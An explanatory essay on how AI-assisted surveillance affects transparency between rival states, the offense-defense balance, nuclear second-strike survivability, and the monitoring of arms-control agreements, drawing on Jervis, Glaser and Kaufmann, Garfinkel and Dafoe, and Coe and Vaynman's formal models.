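# The Offense-Defense Balance and AI-Enabled Transparency Between Rivals

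## What rivals gain and lose by seeing each other

In the study of international security, transparency is how much one rival knows about the other's forces or programs, with or without the other's consent. States have sought it through spies, aircraft, satellites and treaty inspectors, and artificial intelligence (AI) now helps them analyze what those sources collect. More transparency can make war less likely or more likely, depending on what a state learns. Suppose a government fears that a hostile neighbor has two hundred nuclear missiles, and a satellite photograph shows ten. The government can drop its plans to rush to build more missiles, and its generals have less reason to interpret every alarm as the start of an attack. Now suppose that a live feed shows the current locations of the ten truck-borne launchers. The government might be able to destroy all ten before any of them fires,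 and the neighbor, if it learns of the feed, has a reason to fire first.

An image's usefulness against mobile forces depends mostly on its age. After an hour, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 5,000 square kilometers. After five minutes, the area is about 35 square kilometers. Roads and terrain shrink both figures. *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (Townsend 2021) describes satellite imaging as moving from a source of strategic intelligence toward a near-real-time threat to forces in the field.

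### The security dilemma and the two kinds of stability

The neighbor's predicament is an instance of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. The standard treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He gave the example of Britain before the First World War, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size threatened every other country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. Jervis thought inspection could ease the dilemma where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Even perfect inspection cannot rule out that a state will change its mind later, but it relieves immediate worries and gives warning.

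The severity of the security dilemma depends in part on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is, at a given cost, to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. In 1914 trenches and machine guns favored the defender, but the armies learned this only by attacking. Jervis split the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If less, the state can answer a buildup cheaply and an arms race may never start. The second, which matters most once a crisis has begun, is whether it is better, with the forces both sides already own, to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

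Writers often use "strategic stability" to cover both crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. For example, two states that keep their missiles in submarines at sea can both wait out a false alarm. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to build more weapons. A state confident that enough of its missiles would survive an attack can watch a rival dig new silos without increasing its own budget.

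Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argued that crisis instability and arms race instability are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over years. In October 1969 the Chinese defense minister, Lin Biao, ordered a nuclear alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike, and this helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba.

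Critics of this approach object that wars come from politics and that the layout of missile fields decides very little. Acton accepts that wars come from politics, but replies that when relations have already broken down, for whatever reason, neither side should feel pushed to fire by the fear that the other is about to. That seems right, but governments do not always want stability. Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with the theory, also wrote a memo on the Berlin crisis that reached President Kennedy in July 1961. According to Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), it recommended planning for "a war of nerve" in which nuclear explosions would serve as signals of risk. A state that hopes to frighten its rival into backing down also has reasons to want the live feed.

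### Why nuclear weapons have to survive

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate, so it depends on the attacker being unable to find and destroy all of the other side's weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A missile submarine on patrol provides it even if every base at home is destroyed. Survivability is the chance that a weapon or force will still be usable after an attack on it, which is very low for a bomber parked in the open beside a well-known runway. Counterforce attacks, such as a strike on a field of missile silos, target the enemy's weapons, especially nuclear ones, rather than its cities.

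Two books from 1946 framed the argument, as Michael Gerson recounts in a chapter of Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*. Bernard Brodie saw atomic bombs as a threat to cities and thought surprise attack had little use, since no victory would be worth the retaliation. William Borden expected each side to aim its bombs at the other's bombs, in a duel between air bases that a well-planned surprise attack could decide. Brodie's argument holds only if the attack Borden described would fail. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, applied this reasoning to the American bomber fleet, the Strategic Air Command (SAC). RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called a vulnerable SAC "an urgent invitation" and argued that an invulnerable one deters attack.

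Oddly, a state may therefore want its rival's weapons to be safe too. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalls Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telling the Senate he was pleased to see the Soviets developing invulnerable forces. When some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, McNamara answered that Soviet leaders could not consider striking the United States unless they thought themselves vulnerable to an American strike. Jervis made the general case that, although nobody can defend cities against nuclear weapons, the result when both sides have second-strike capability is much the same as if defense had the advantage. Security is relatively cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither has reason to strike first.

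*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways states protect their nuclear weapons. Hardening puts missiles in reinforced silos and bunkers, which protect them even if the attacker knows where they are, unless warheads land close enough. Concealment keeps launchers and submarines hidden and moving, so the attacker doesn't know where to aim. Redundancy means having a force large and varied enough that some of it survives an attack.

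A hypothetical example shows how hiding and redundancy work together. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of locating each of ten mobile launchers in time, and a 90 percent chance of destroying each one it locates, then each launcher has an 82 percent chance of surviving (1 − 0.2 × 0.9). About eight survive on average, and the chance that the attacker destroys all ten is roughly one in 28 million. If the chance of locating each launcher rises to 90 percent, about two survive on average, and the chance of destroying all ten rises to 12 percent, which a desperate leader might accept. With forty launchers and the same 90 percent chance of locating each one, about eight survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all falls to about one in 4,600. These calculations assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others, which overstates the defender's safety because one broken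 code could expose them all.

This is why Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, warned that a low limit on missiles can be more dangerous than a high one when surprise attack is a concern. The danger depends on how many missiles a state would have left after being hit. Leitenberg (2026) points out that a country's counterforce capability depends on how the target has hardened and dispersed its forces, on the accuracy and yield of the attacker's weapons, and on whether the attacker has already been hit.

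### Four kinds of information

A watcher may learn how much a rival has, where it is now, what it can do, and what the rival intends.

Knowing how many weapons a rival has mostly reassures a state if the number is lower than it feared. The American alarm around 1960 over a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, for example, was about the number of missiles. A count also lets a state check whether its rival is keeping to a treaty limit. An attacker learns from it how many weapons it would have to destroy, but not where they are. Accordingly, in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen wanted intelligence on both the number and the location of enemy forces for the counterforce mission. A count can still be dangerous in two cases. Counting missiles in fixed silos also reveals where they are, and a very low count, such as ten, can tempt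 an attacker because a planner can imagine destroying that many.

Of the four, present location helps an attack most, because it is what an attacker lacks against mobile forces. It can also give some reassurance, since submarines at the pier and launchers in their garages are evidence that nobody is preparing to fire. But collecting it can cause the alarm it was meant to reduce. *When Is More Actually Less?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of a state that sends unmanned underwater vehicles into a rival's port to see whether missile submarines are putting to sea. The rival may conclude that the state is preparing to sink the submarines.

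Knowing what a rival's force can do, including its range, accuracy and readiness, can reassure a state or help it attack. This knowledge reassures when it shows that the rival could not carry out the attack the state fears. At Washington in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat, quoted by Jervis, later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." Technical details can also help an attacker, for example by revealing how much blast a silo door can withstand or which directions a radar does not cover.

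Seeing a rival's intentions would reassure a state most, but no sensor can observe them, so governments infer them from the other three. In January 1939, Mussolini told British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the further arms were for. His inference was sound, but Jervis warned that many others are not, because states underestimate how much they threaten their rivals and so mistake the response for aggression. Knowing a rival's intentions doesn't help an attacker find targets, but a state that learns its rival plans to back down can press harder.

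### Watching with and without consent

Unilateral monitoring means watching a rival without its help, by satellite, interception or spies. Treaties call the lawful methods "national technical means." Cooperative monitoring uses methods the observed state permits, such as inspections, overflights or declared data. Either can be used for verification, which means judging whether a state is keeping an agreed commitment.

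Inspectors and satellites miss different things. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can enter a building, read its records and leave seals and cameras behind, but for most of the agency's history they concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991, as Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Satellites can also photograph undeclared sites, but only from the outside.

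Consent also gives the watched state some control over what leaks. It can bargain over which rooms inspectors enter, how often they come and how old the data are when it hands them over, whereas it can only hide from a satellite. The bargaining is hard because monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an attacker needs, the transparency-security trade-off that Vaynman (2021) analyzes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. Cooperative monitoring between the two largest nuclear powers has recently shrunk. New START, the last treaty that bound the United States and Russia to open their strategic forces to each other, expired on 5 February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*. AI programs may also become worth verifying if states come to want proof that a rival's progress will not undermine their deterrents,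 a need that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) anticipates.

### What AI adds to sensing

For a long time there were too few analysts to study all the images. Commercial satellites now supply high-resolution images daily, far more than any staff could study, so AI is used first to sort them. Software compares today's image with yesterday's and passes on the few that show a change. Change-detection programs can also pick out moving objects in images from synthetic aperture radar, which uses radio echoes and so works at night and through cloud.

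AI also combines different kinds of data. The organization that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses machine learning to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. It draws on seismic waves, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the ocean and traces of radioactive material, according to Allison and Herzog. Intelligence agencies search trade, banking and shipping records together for signs of illicit purchases. The same method could find a missile launcher even if no single clue were enough. A burst of radio traffic might place it somewhere in a valley, radar might show six trucks of about the right length there, and a heat image might show that one has its engine running.

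Another change is the shift from occasional to continuous surveillance. CSIS describes high-altitude unmanned craft that stay up for more than three weeks, and underwater vehicles that can loiter near submarine patrol routes and record patterns of behavior. Continuous collection is of little use unless machines can analyze the data as fast as it arrives. Together, these changes shorten the time between an event and a commander's knowledge of it, and that delay provides most of the protection for mobile weapons. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, fears that states could no longer count on retaliating if sensors and data analysis exposed their mobile missiles and submarines.

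Algorithms cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up, and Allison and Herzog observe that automatically detecting nuclear activity remains difficult because states deliberately obscure the signs.

### Verify or attack

Faster sorting helps a treaty monitor scan a thousand sites and helps a targeting officer find one truck, so knowing that a technology improves "transparency" is of little use on its own. It is more useful to ask what a new source of information lets the watcher verify and what it lets the watcher attack. An inspector's yearly count of mobile launchers verifies compliance with a ceiling but is nearly useless for targeting once the launchers have driven off. An early-warning radar verifies that no missiles are on the way but locates nothing on the ground. Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive, and CSIS attributes the good reputation of the Cold War ones to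 their being "designed to detect attacks, not to predict them."

CSIS also counts as stabilizing the American network of seafloor hydrophones that listened for Soviet submarines, but this case is less clear-cut. Jervis considers locating the other side's missile submarines the hardest task for a state that wants to escape retaliation, and detecting one with a hydrophone is a first step. CSIS calls the network benign because it could not roam the ocean or follow the submarines it detected. That reasoning holds only while the listener has no aircraft or submarine that can reach the spot before the detected submarine has moved away.

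## Offense-defense theory and the place of sensing in it

Jervis's theory of the security dilemma has two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, and the other, which later writers call offense-defense distinguishability, is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state differ from those it would need for an attack. If they differ, a state can make itself safer without making its neighbors less safe. A line of hydrophones is ambiguous in this respect, because whether it threatens anyone depends on what else its owner has.

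### Four worlds

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued over whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon's character depends on "which end of it you are looking at." Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could recognize clear cases of each even without a fine line between them. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. Forts can shelter an army but cannot occupy a neighbor's land. Heavy mobile guns are especially good at destroying forts, so a state planning an invasion needs them more than its victim does. Many weapons fall in between, such as antiaircraft missiles, which can only hit planes that come within range. Yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield.

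Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds, and Jervis described a nuclear version of each.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous." Europe before 1914 comes close. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's weapons. | The security dilemma persists, but states can often find compatible policies. Most of history fits here. Nuclear version: both sides rely on well-protected land missiles with one warhead each. |
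| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. A buildup gives warning. Nuclear version: both sides rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting works well. | "Doubly stable." Nuclear version: both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can reliably find. |

In both nuclear cases on the bottom row, the missiles are at sea, and the main difference is whether anyone can find the submarines. Better detection could therefore move two rivals out of the safest world even if neither builds a new missile.

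Leaders' behavior also depends on whether they know if offense or defense has the advantage, and accurate information about the military balance calms them only if that balance rewards waiting. Jervis thinks Europe would have been doubly stable before 1914 if its governments had understood how much trenches and machine guns favored the defender. In his view, the 1950s would have been more hazardous if leaders had understood how easily their bombers and early missiles could be destroyed on the ground, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

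### The balance as a ratio of costs

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a defender spends $10 billion on its army and a neighbor would need $30 billion of forces to conquer it. The balance is 3 to 1, and a neighbor with only $24 billion would not attack.

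The same satellites can move the balance in either direction. Suppose the neighbor spends $2 billion on satellites that locate the defender's reserves and ammunition, and so needs only $18 billion of troops. Conquest now costs $20 billion, the balance has fallen to 2 to 1, and the neighbor can afford the war. If the defender buys the satellites instead and uses them to see where an attack is coming, the neighbor might need $48 billion against the defender's $12 billion, a balance of 4 to 1.

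Glaser and Kaufmann treat the advantage of moving first as separate from the offense-defense balance. The distinction helps in analyzing sensors because a sensor can make a surprise attack more rewarding without changing the cost of conquest. For example, a photograph of every aircraft on a rival's airfields is very valuable on the first morning of a war but nearly worthless a day later, when the planes have scattered.

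Van Evera (1998) argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. James Fearon suggested that easy offense on land may instead deter cautious leaders by making war riskier. Scholars have since tested such claims statistically, with mixed results.

### One satellite, three effects

Suppose a radar satellite system passes over a tense border once an hour. One state keeps its tank divisions 300 kilometers behind the line, about a twelve-hour drive at 25 kilometers an hour.

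The satellites favor the defender by making surprise difficult. If the tanks leave their garrisons, the defender learns of it within an hour or two and has about ten hours to move its reserves. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a model that shows how much this warning could help. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the front, while the attacker masses at as few points as possible. Suppose the front has ten possible points of attack, each side has an army just large enough to fill one point, and breaking through requires twice the defender's strength at that point. The defender then has a tenth of its army at the point of attack, and 80 percent of the attacker's army gets through. But if a satellite shows where the attack is heading in time for the defender to move half its army there, none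 of the attacker's army gets through. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a long deception campaign to keep Germany from learning where they would attack, and German commanders spread their forces over many plausible beaches.

The satellites also help the attacker find targets, including the defender's fuel dumps and bridges, which cannot move. An artillery battery that stays in one place for two hours will appear in an image within the first hour, which leaves at least an hour for a missile to hit it.

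The satellites can also make offensive and defensive postures easier to tell apart. Over several months, radar images may show whether a neighbor is digging trenches and laying obstacles or parking bridge-building vehicles near the border. Better sensing makes an aggressor's purchases harder to disguise. Jervis expected peaceful states to get advance warning of aggression when the two postures differ, but only if an aggressor cannot disguise its purchases and needs a fair amount of time to make them.

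How recent an image must be depends on its use. Images several weeks old can be enough to judge a neighbor's posture, but warning of an attack requires images from the same day, and hitting a mobile battery requires one less than an hour or so old. Two rivals who agreed to exchange images a month late could therefore learn a good deal about each other's intentions while giving away few mobile targets.

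### The nuclear reversal

Nuclear deterrence reverses some of these labels. In Jervis's phrase, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense." Suppose two states each have 100 warheads that can reach the other's cities. One develops sensors and missiles that can destroy 95 of the rival's warheads before launch, and interceptors that can stop the remaining five. Its leaders may believe they are protecting their people, but the rival can no longer retaliate, and both crisis stability and arms-race stability are gone.

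Some arms controllers of the 1970s opposed missile interceptors around cities, where they could weaken retaliation, but favored them around missile fields, where they help a force survive to retaliate. By the same reasoning, a missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city counts as defensive, because its owner could use it only to retaliate.

Sensors that find hidden missiles, like interceptors around cities, threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. Jervis pointed out that missile submarines do not threaten each other, so each side can build as many as it likes without alarming its rival. A state could show restraint by not developing the means to find and sink them. He saw two difficulties with this. A state has to study submarine hunting to learn whether its own submarines are safe. It may also want to hunt the attack submarines that threaten its shipping, using equipment that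 could find missile submarines too.

Both difficulties apply to AI-assisted searches on land. An army that wants to know how well its launchers are hidden has to build or borrow a good detector and test it on them, and that detector could then be used to find a rival's launchers. Drones and software used to find conventional rocket trucks will also find nuclear launchers of a similar size. Jervis judged that a navy could protect its shipping without endangering the other side's missile submarines, though not easily. He thought the United States might do well to give up some capability to reassure the Soviet Union.

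### Objections and replies

Critics say that nobody can measure the offense-defense balance. Early analyses of the 1973 war, for example, concluded that cheap antitank and antiaircraft missiles had restored the defense's advantage. Further study cast doubt on this, and five years after the war Jervis declined to give a firm judgment. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics exaggerate the difficulty, since military planners routinely estimate the forces a particular campaign would require. That seems right for two known armies on known ground, but much less so for a whole technological era. The political scientist Richard Betts raised a related problem in a review of Van Evera's work, which counted diplomacy and social structure as part of the balance, along with technology and geography. A balance that includes so much is hard to distinguish from a forecast of who would win.

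Another political scientist, Keir Lieber, argued that the great military technologies seldom favored one side in the way the theory expects. Railroads, which were supposed to speed up invasions, helped the defense in 1914, when the French could bring up reserves by train while the advancing Germans marched farther from their railheads. Tanks led the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, but a concentrated French tank reserve would have been the best means of cutting it off.

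Sean Lynn-Jones answered earlier critics by arguing that the theory depends on how much a state must invest to attack successfully, compared with what its opponent has invested in defense, and not on sorting weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. This is a good answer for the investment ratio, and it suits sensors, since a radar satellite fits neither kind. But it does not work for Jervis's other variable, which requires observers to tell offensive and defensive postures apart.

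The same point holds for AI. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) discuss harm to society rather than rival armies, but their reasoning applies to both. Pattern-recognition software that detects anomalies can also help an attacker avoid detection. They conclude that whether an AI system serves offense or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it.

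Stephen Biddle, who studies land warfare, emphasized how armies fight. Troops who disperse, dig in and use cover can survive weapons that would slaughter troops in the open, so the same technology produces very different results against different armies. In his account of Operation Anaconda, an American attack in Afghanistan in 2002, commanders aimed every available surveillance system at a battlefield of about ten kilometers by ten, and still found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions before their soldiers ran into them. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, but the case is still a reason not to infer what an army will find from what its sensors can detect on a test range.

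Glaser and Kaufmann deal with this by assuming that both sides use their forces about as well as they can. This keeps the concept simple, but the balance may then describe a war that neither army is able to fight. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* applies its framework to Taiwan and finds that drones could strengthen the island's defense by wearing down an invader, complicating its supply and making the outcome harder to predict. But this depends on affordable purchases, sustained production and changes in military doctrine, which lends considerable support to Biddle's argument.

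### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the offense-defense balance can change as both sides spend more, although most versions of the theory treat it as fixed for a given technology. If it were fixed and $3 million of offense just defeated $1 million of defense, then $6 million would just defeat $2 million. But a wall along half a border gives far less than half the protection of a complete wall, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the defender's spending can therefore more than double the protection.

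In their invasion model, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. On the same ten-point front, with armies measured in units that can fill one point, 0.8 of a unit breaks through when each side has one unit. That rises to 1.2 units when each side has two, then falls to 0.8 when each has four and zero when each has five. More troops at first let the attacker exploit gaps in the line, but the front is finite, so the defender eventually has enough troops to close every gap.

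Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attacker's overall success must depend on breaking through at individual points, so that even one breakthrough matters and an attack without any fails. They think drone swarms may meet these conditions. Missile defense probably does not, because defenders cannot fill the sky with interceptors without some of them colliding.

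They did not study the search for hidden weapons, but their method is useful there. Here the searcher, who is the potential attacker, is the one trying to fill a finite space. Suppose a missile launcher needs 30 minutes to drive from one tunnel to another, and satellites pass overhead at regular intervals on a schedule its crew does not know. If they pass every six hours, the chance that they see a given drive is about 8 percent. At every two hours it is 25 percent, and at every half hour it is 100 percent. A crew that knows the schedule can avoid being seen until the gaps shrink to 30 minutes, at which point the satellites see every drive. The early stages of a sensor buildup may therefore look harmless to the hider, who has little time to respond to the last ones.

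Hiders can also search for the signs that give them away. Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main model concerns software flaws, which a defender can repair if it discovers them before the attacker uses them. The same model would apply to signs of a launcher force, such as a pattern of fuel deliveries or a particular radio signal. Suppose there are ten such signs, and each side finds some of them at random. If each side finds two, the watcher will on average have 1.6 signs that the hider has not noticed. That figure rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. The model predicts that similar tools help the defender, because both sides then tend to find the same things. AI makes searching easier for both sides, and commercial satellite images even let a hider see its own bases much as a watcher does. The comparison fails for signs that a hider can notice but not remove,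 such as the tracks and engine heat of a heavy truck on the move.

Adding launchers can protect a force even if the attacker adds missiles at the same rate. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for missile defense, in which each interceptor has a fixed chance of stopping its target. The same formula can be used to calculate how many launchers survive a first strike. If an attacker fires two missiles at each of 20 launchers, and each missile has a 70 percent chance of finding and destroying its target, an average of 1.8 launchers survive. If both forces grow tenfold, to 200 launchers and 400 missiles, 18 survive. This helps the hider because retaliation depends on the number of weapons that survive, not the share. But if better sensors also raise each missile's chance from 70 to 90 percent, only two of the 200 launchers survive, about as many as before the forces grew.

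Corsi and colleagues note that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than mounting a comprehensive defense. This is true for a single launcher, because an observer can find it through any one sign the crew fails to hide. Against the whole force, however, the attacker needs more coordination than the defender, because it has to find nearly every launcher at about the same time.

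### When to reveal a capability

Hiders can remove only the signs they suspect a watcher of using, so a watcher gains by keeping its methods secret. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. However, a secret capability can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but the device deters no one because the Soviets haven't yet told anybody about it.

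In *Conceal or Reveal?*, published in *International Security*, Brendan Green and Austin Long examine when states reveal secret capabilities to their rivals. Revealing a capability may help the rival find a countermeasure, but concealing it leaves the rival "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power." Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think long peacetime rivalries give states more reason to do so. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if the state could potentially duplicate it and if the rival's ability to respond is in doubt.

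A navy that can track submarines in three ways can reveal one of them to impress a rival, but a navy with only one method would risk losing its ability to track them. The time a rival needs to respond also matters. A country that learns its submarines are too noisy may need a decade to replace them, but one that learns its code has been broken can change it that night. By this reasoning, states should advertise their sensors when the target cannot easily change what gives it away. They should be most secretive about AI methods that rely on some small habit of the other side, since habits are easy to change.

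Disclosure can also be partial, with a state choosing what to show, how and when. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken studies how the United States handled information about the B-1 bomber, the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, and the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of missile-interception tests. Showing a technology to a rival may also reveal it to everyone else, and in *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the risk that revealed technologies will spread.

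A state that can track its rival's hidden nuclear launchers creates a danger whether it keeps this ability secret or reveals it. If it keeps the secret, it does not frighten the rival into firing early, but the rival has no reason to fix the weakness, and the state may be tempted to exploit it. If it reveals the ability, the rival can hide its launchers better or build more of them, but any crisis before then will be more dangerous. Monitoring an arms agreement raises a similar problem. A state that uses a secret method to catch its rival cheating can either publish the evidence and lose the method, or protect the method and let the violation pass.

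## Formal models of monitoring and of technology races

Rivals seldom make arms agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. This is puzzling because the world's militaries cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and two rivals could save much of their share by negotiating the outcome that arming would have produced. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that a state can dispel this fear by allowing inspections. To explain why states so often refuse, the paper uses a mathematical model of the trade-off between transparency and security.

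### The players and what they stand to gain

The model has two states, a watcher and a state that might arm. They divide something both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in every period. The watcher begins each period by offering a division or by taking a step such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all these steps as "conflict" because each uses up resources to preserve the watcher's power. If the watcher makes an offer, the other state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money trying to arm.

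The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a payoff next period, as a fraction of the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that the watcher detects an attempt | To be found |
| Watcher's conflict value | What the watcher expects to get from conflict | 6 |
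| Other state's conflict value, unarmed | What it expects if conflict comes now | 3.5 |
| Other state's conflict value, armed | What it expects after an attempt succeeds | 8.5 |

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the stream of payoffs (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) adds up to 10. Conflict leaves the two states with 9.5 between them, so it wastes 0.5. The watcher may miss an attempt but never raises a false alarm. Once an attempt succeeds, everybody knows, because the newly armed state wants to use its power in bargaining.

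Suppose first that the two have no agreement. An attempt costs 0.05 and brings a 10 percent chance of gaining 5, which is worth 0.45 after discounting, so the state tries to arm. By trying repeatedly it can expect about 3.76, even if the watcher offers it nothing in the meantime. The attempts will cost about 0.26 in total, which leaves 9.74 to share. The watcher will not accept less than 6, so together the two require 9.76, slightly more than is available. No peaceful division satisfies both, so the watcher fights.

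In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may keep inspectors out even though everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is hiding forbidden weapons, as the United States learned in Iraq.

### Agreements that need no inspectors

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the state promises not to arm, and the watcher gives it a larger share in return. The watcher relies on unilateral monitoring alone. If it detects an attempt, the two go back to conflict. Such a deal is possible only if

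δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ × (Wₙ − V) − k

Here S is the waste the deal avoids (0.5), Wₙ is the value of conflict to the state once it is armed (8.5), and V is what the state gets if the deal collapses (3.5).

The right side is the temptation to cheat, 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05, or 0.40. On the left, the watcher can offer at most the 0.5 saved as a reward for good behavior, which is worth 0.45 after discounting. A cheater loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the watcher detects it. So 0.45 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) must be at least 0.40, which requires τ to be at least 0.88. The deal is therefore possible with satellites that detect 90 percent of attempts in each period, but not with satellites that detect 80 percent.

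Coe and Vaynman call the minimum monitoring that an arms agreement needs the transparency requirement. It rises with how quickly a state could arm and how much difference arming would make. A country with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer monitoring than one without. An agreement that allows each side a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter most when the other side has none. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance because they are large and look unlike anything civilian.

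The detection rate the watcher needs depends heavily on how quickly it can respond. If it can check and respond twice in the time it used to take to do so once, so that each attempt to cheat costs 0.025 and has only a 5 percent chance of success, the rate it needs at each check falls from 0.88 to about 0.42. Two such checks together catch only about two-thirds of continuing cheaters, but a cheater is less likely to finish before the watcher responds. This is a strong argument for using continuous surveillance for verification, even if each look is unreliable.

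### Agreements that need inspectors

If the watcher cannot detect cheating well enough on its own, the state can accept cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, in what Coe and Vaynman call an open deal. If openness did the state no military harm, the two could always reach such a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could keep opening up until the detection rate was high enough. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both sides roughly where they would have been without a deal, so neither would lose by signing. The argument relies on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that periods are short. If a state could finish arming before anyone reacted, even certain detection might not deter it.

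Inspectors learn other things too, such as where the bunkers are and which units are short of fuel. Their visits may therefore raise the watcher's conflict value, which becomes Wₒ. An open deal then has to meet a second condition:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λWₙ + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

In the example, the two sides divide a total value of 10. The state can always expel the inspectors and then try to arm, which is worth about 3.94 to it. The deal must give it at least that much, which leaves at most 6.06 for the watcher. If the inspectors' knowledge raises the watcher's conflict value above 6.06, the watcher would rather attack than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on openness the security requirement.

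Four hypothetical arrangements show how both requirements work. The table assumes that whatever the watcher gains in a conflict, the other state loses.

| Monitoring | Detection per period | Watcher's conflict value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 0.50 | 6.00 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| Satellites and declared data | 0.70 | 6.01 | No deal, because cheating pays |
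| Regular visits to one factory | 0.92 | 6.04 | Deal |
| Visits to any site at any time | 0.99 | 6.30 | No deal, because the watcher would attack |

The obstacle in the last row is that the monitoring state cannot commit to not using what it learns against the other state. The other state foresees this and keeps inspectors out, so the monitoring state cannot be sure whether its rival is arming. Earlier theorists had shown that hidden arming can lead to war. Coe and Vaynman add that secrecy alone cannot cause war, because a state that did not fear exploitation could end the secrecy.

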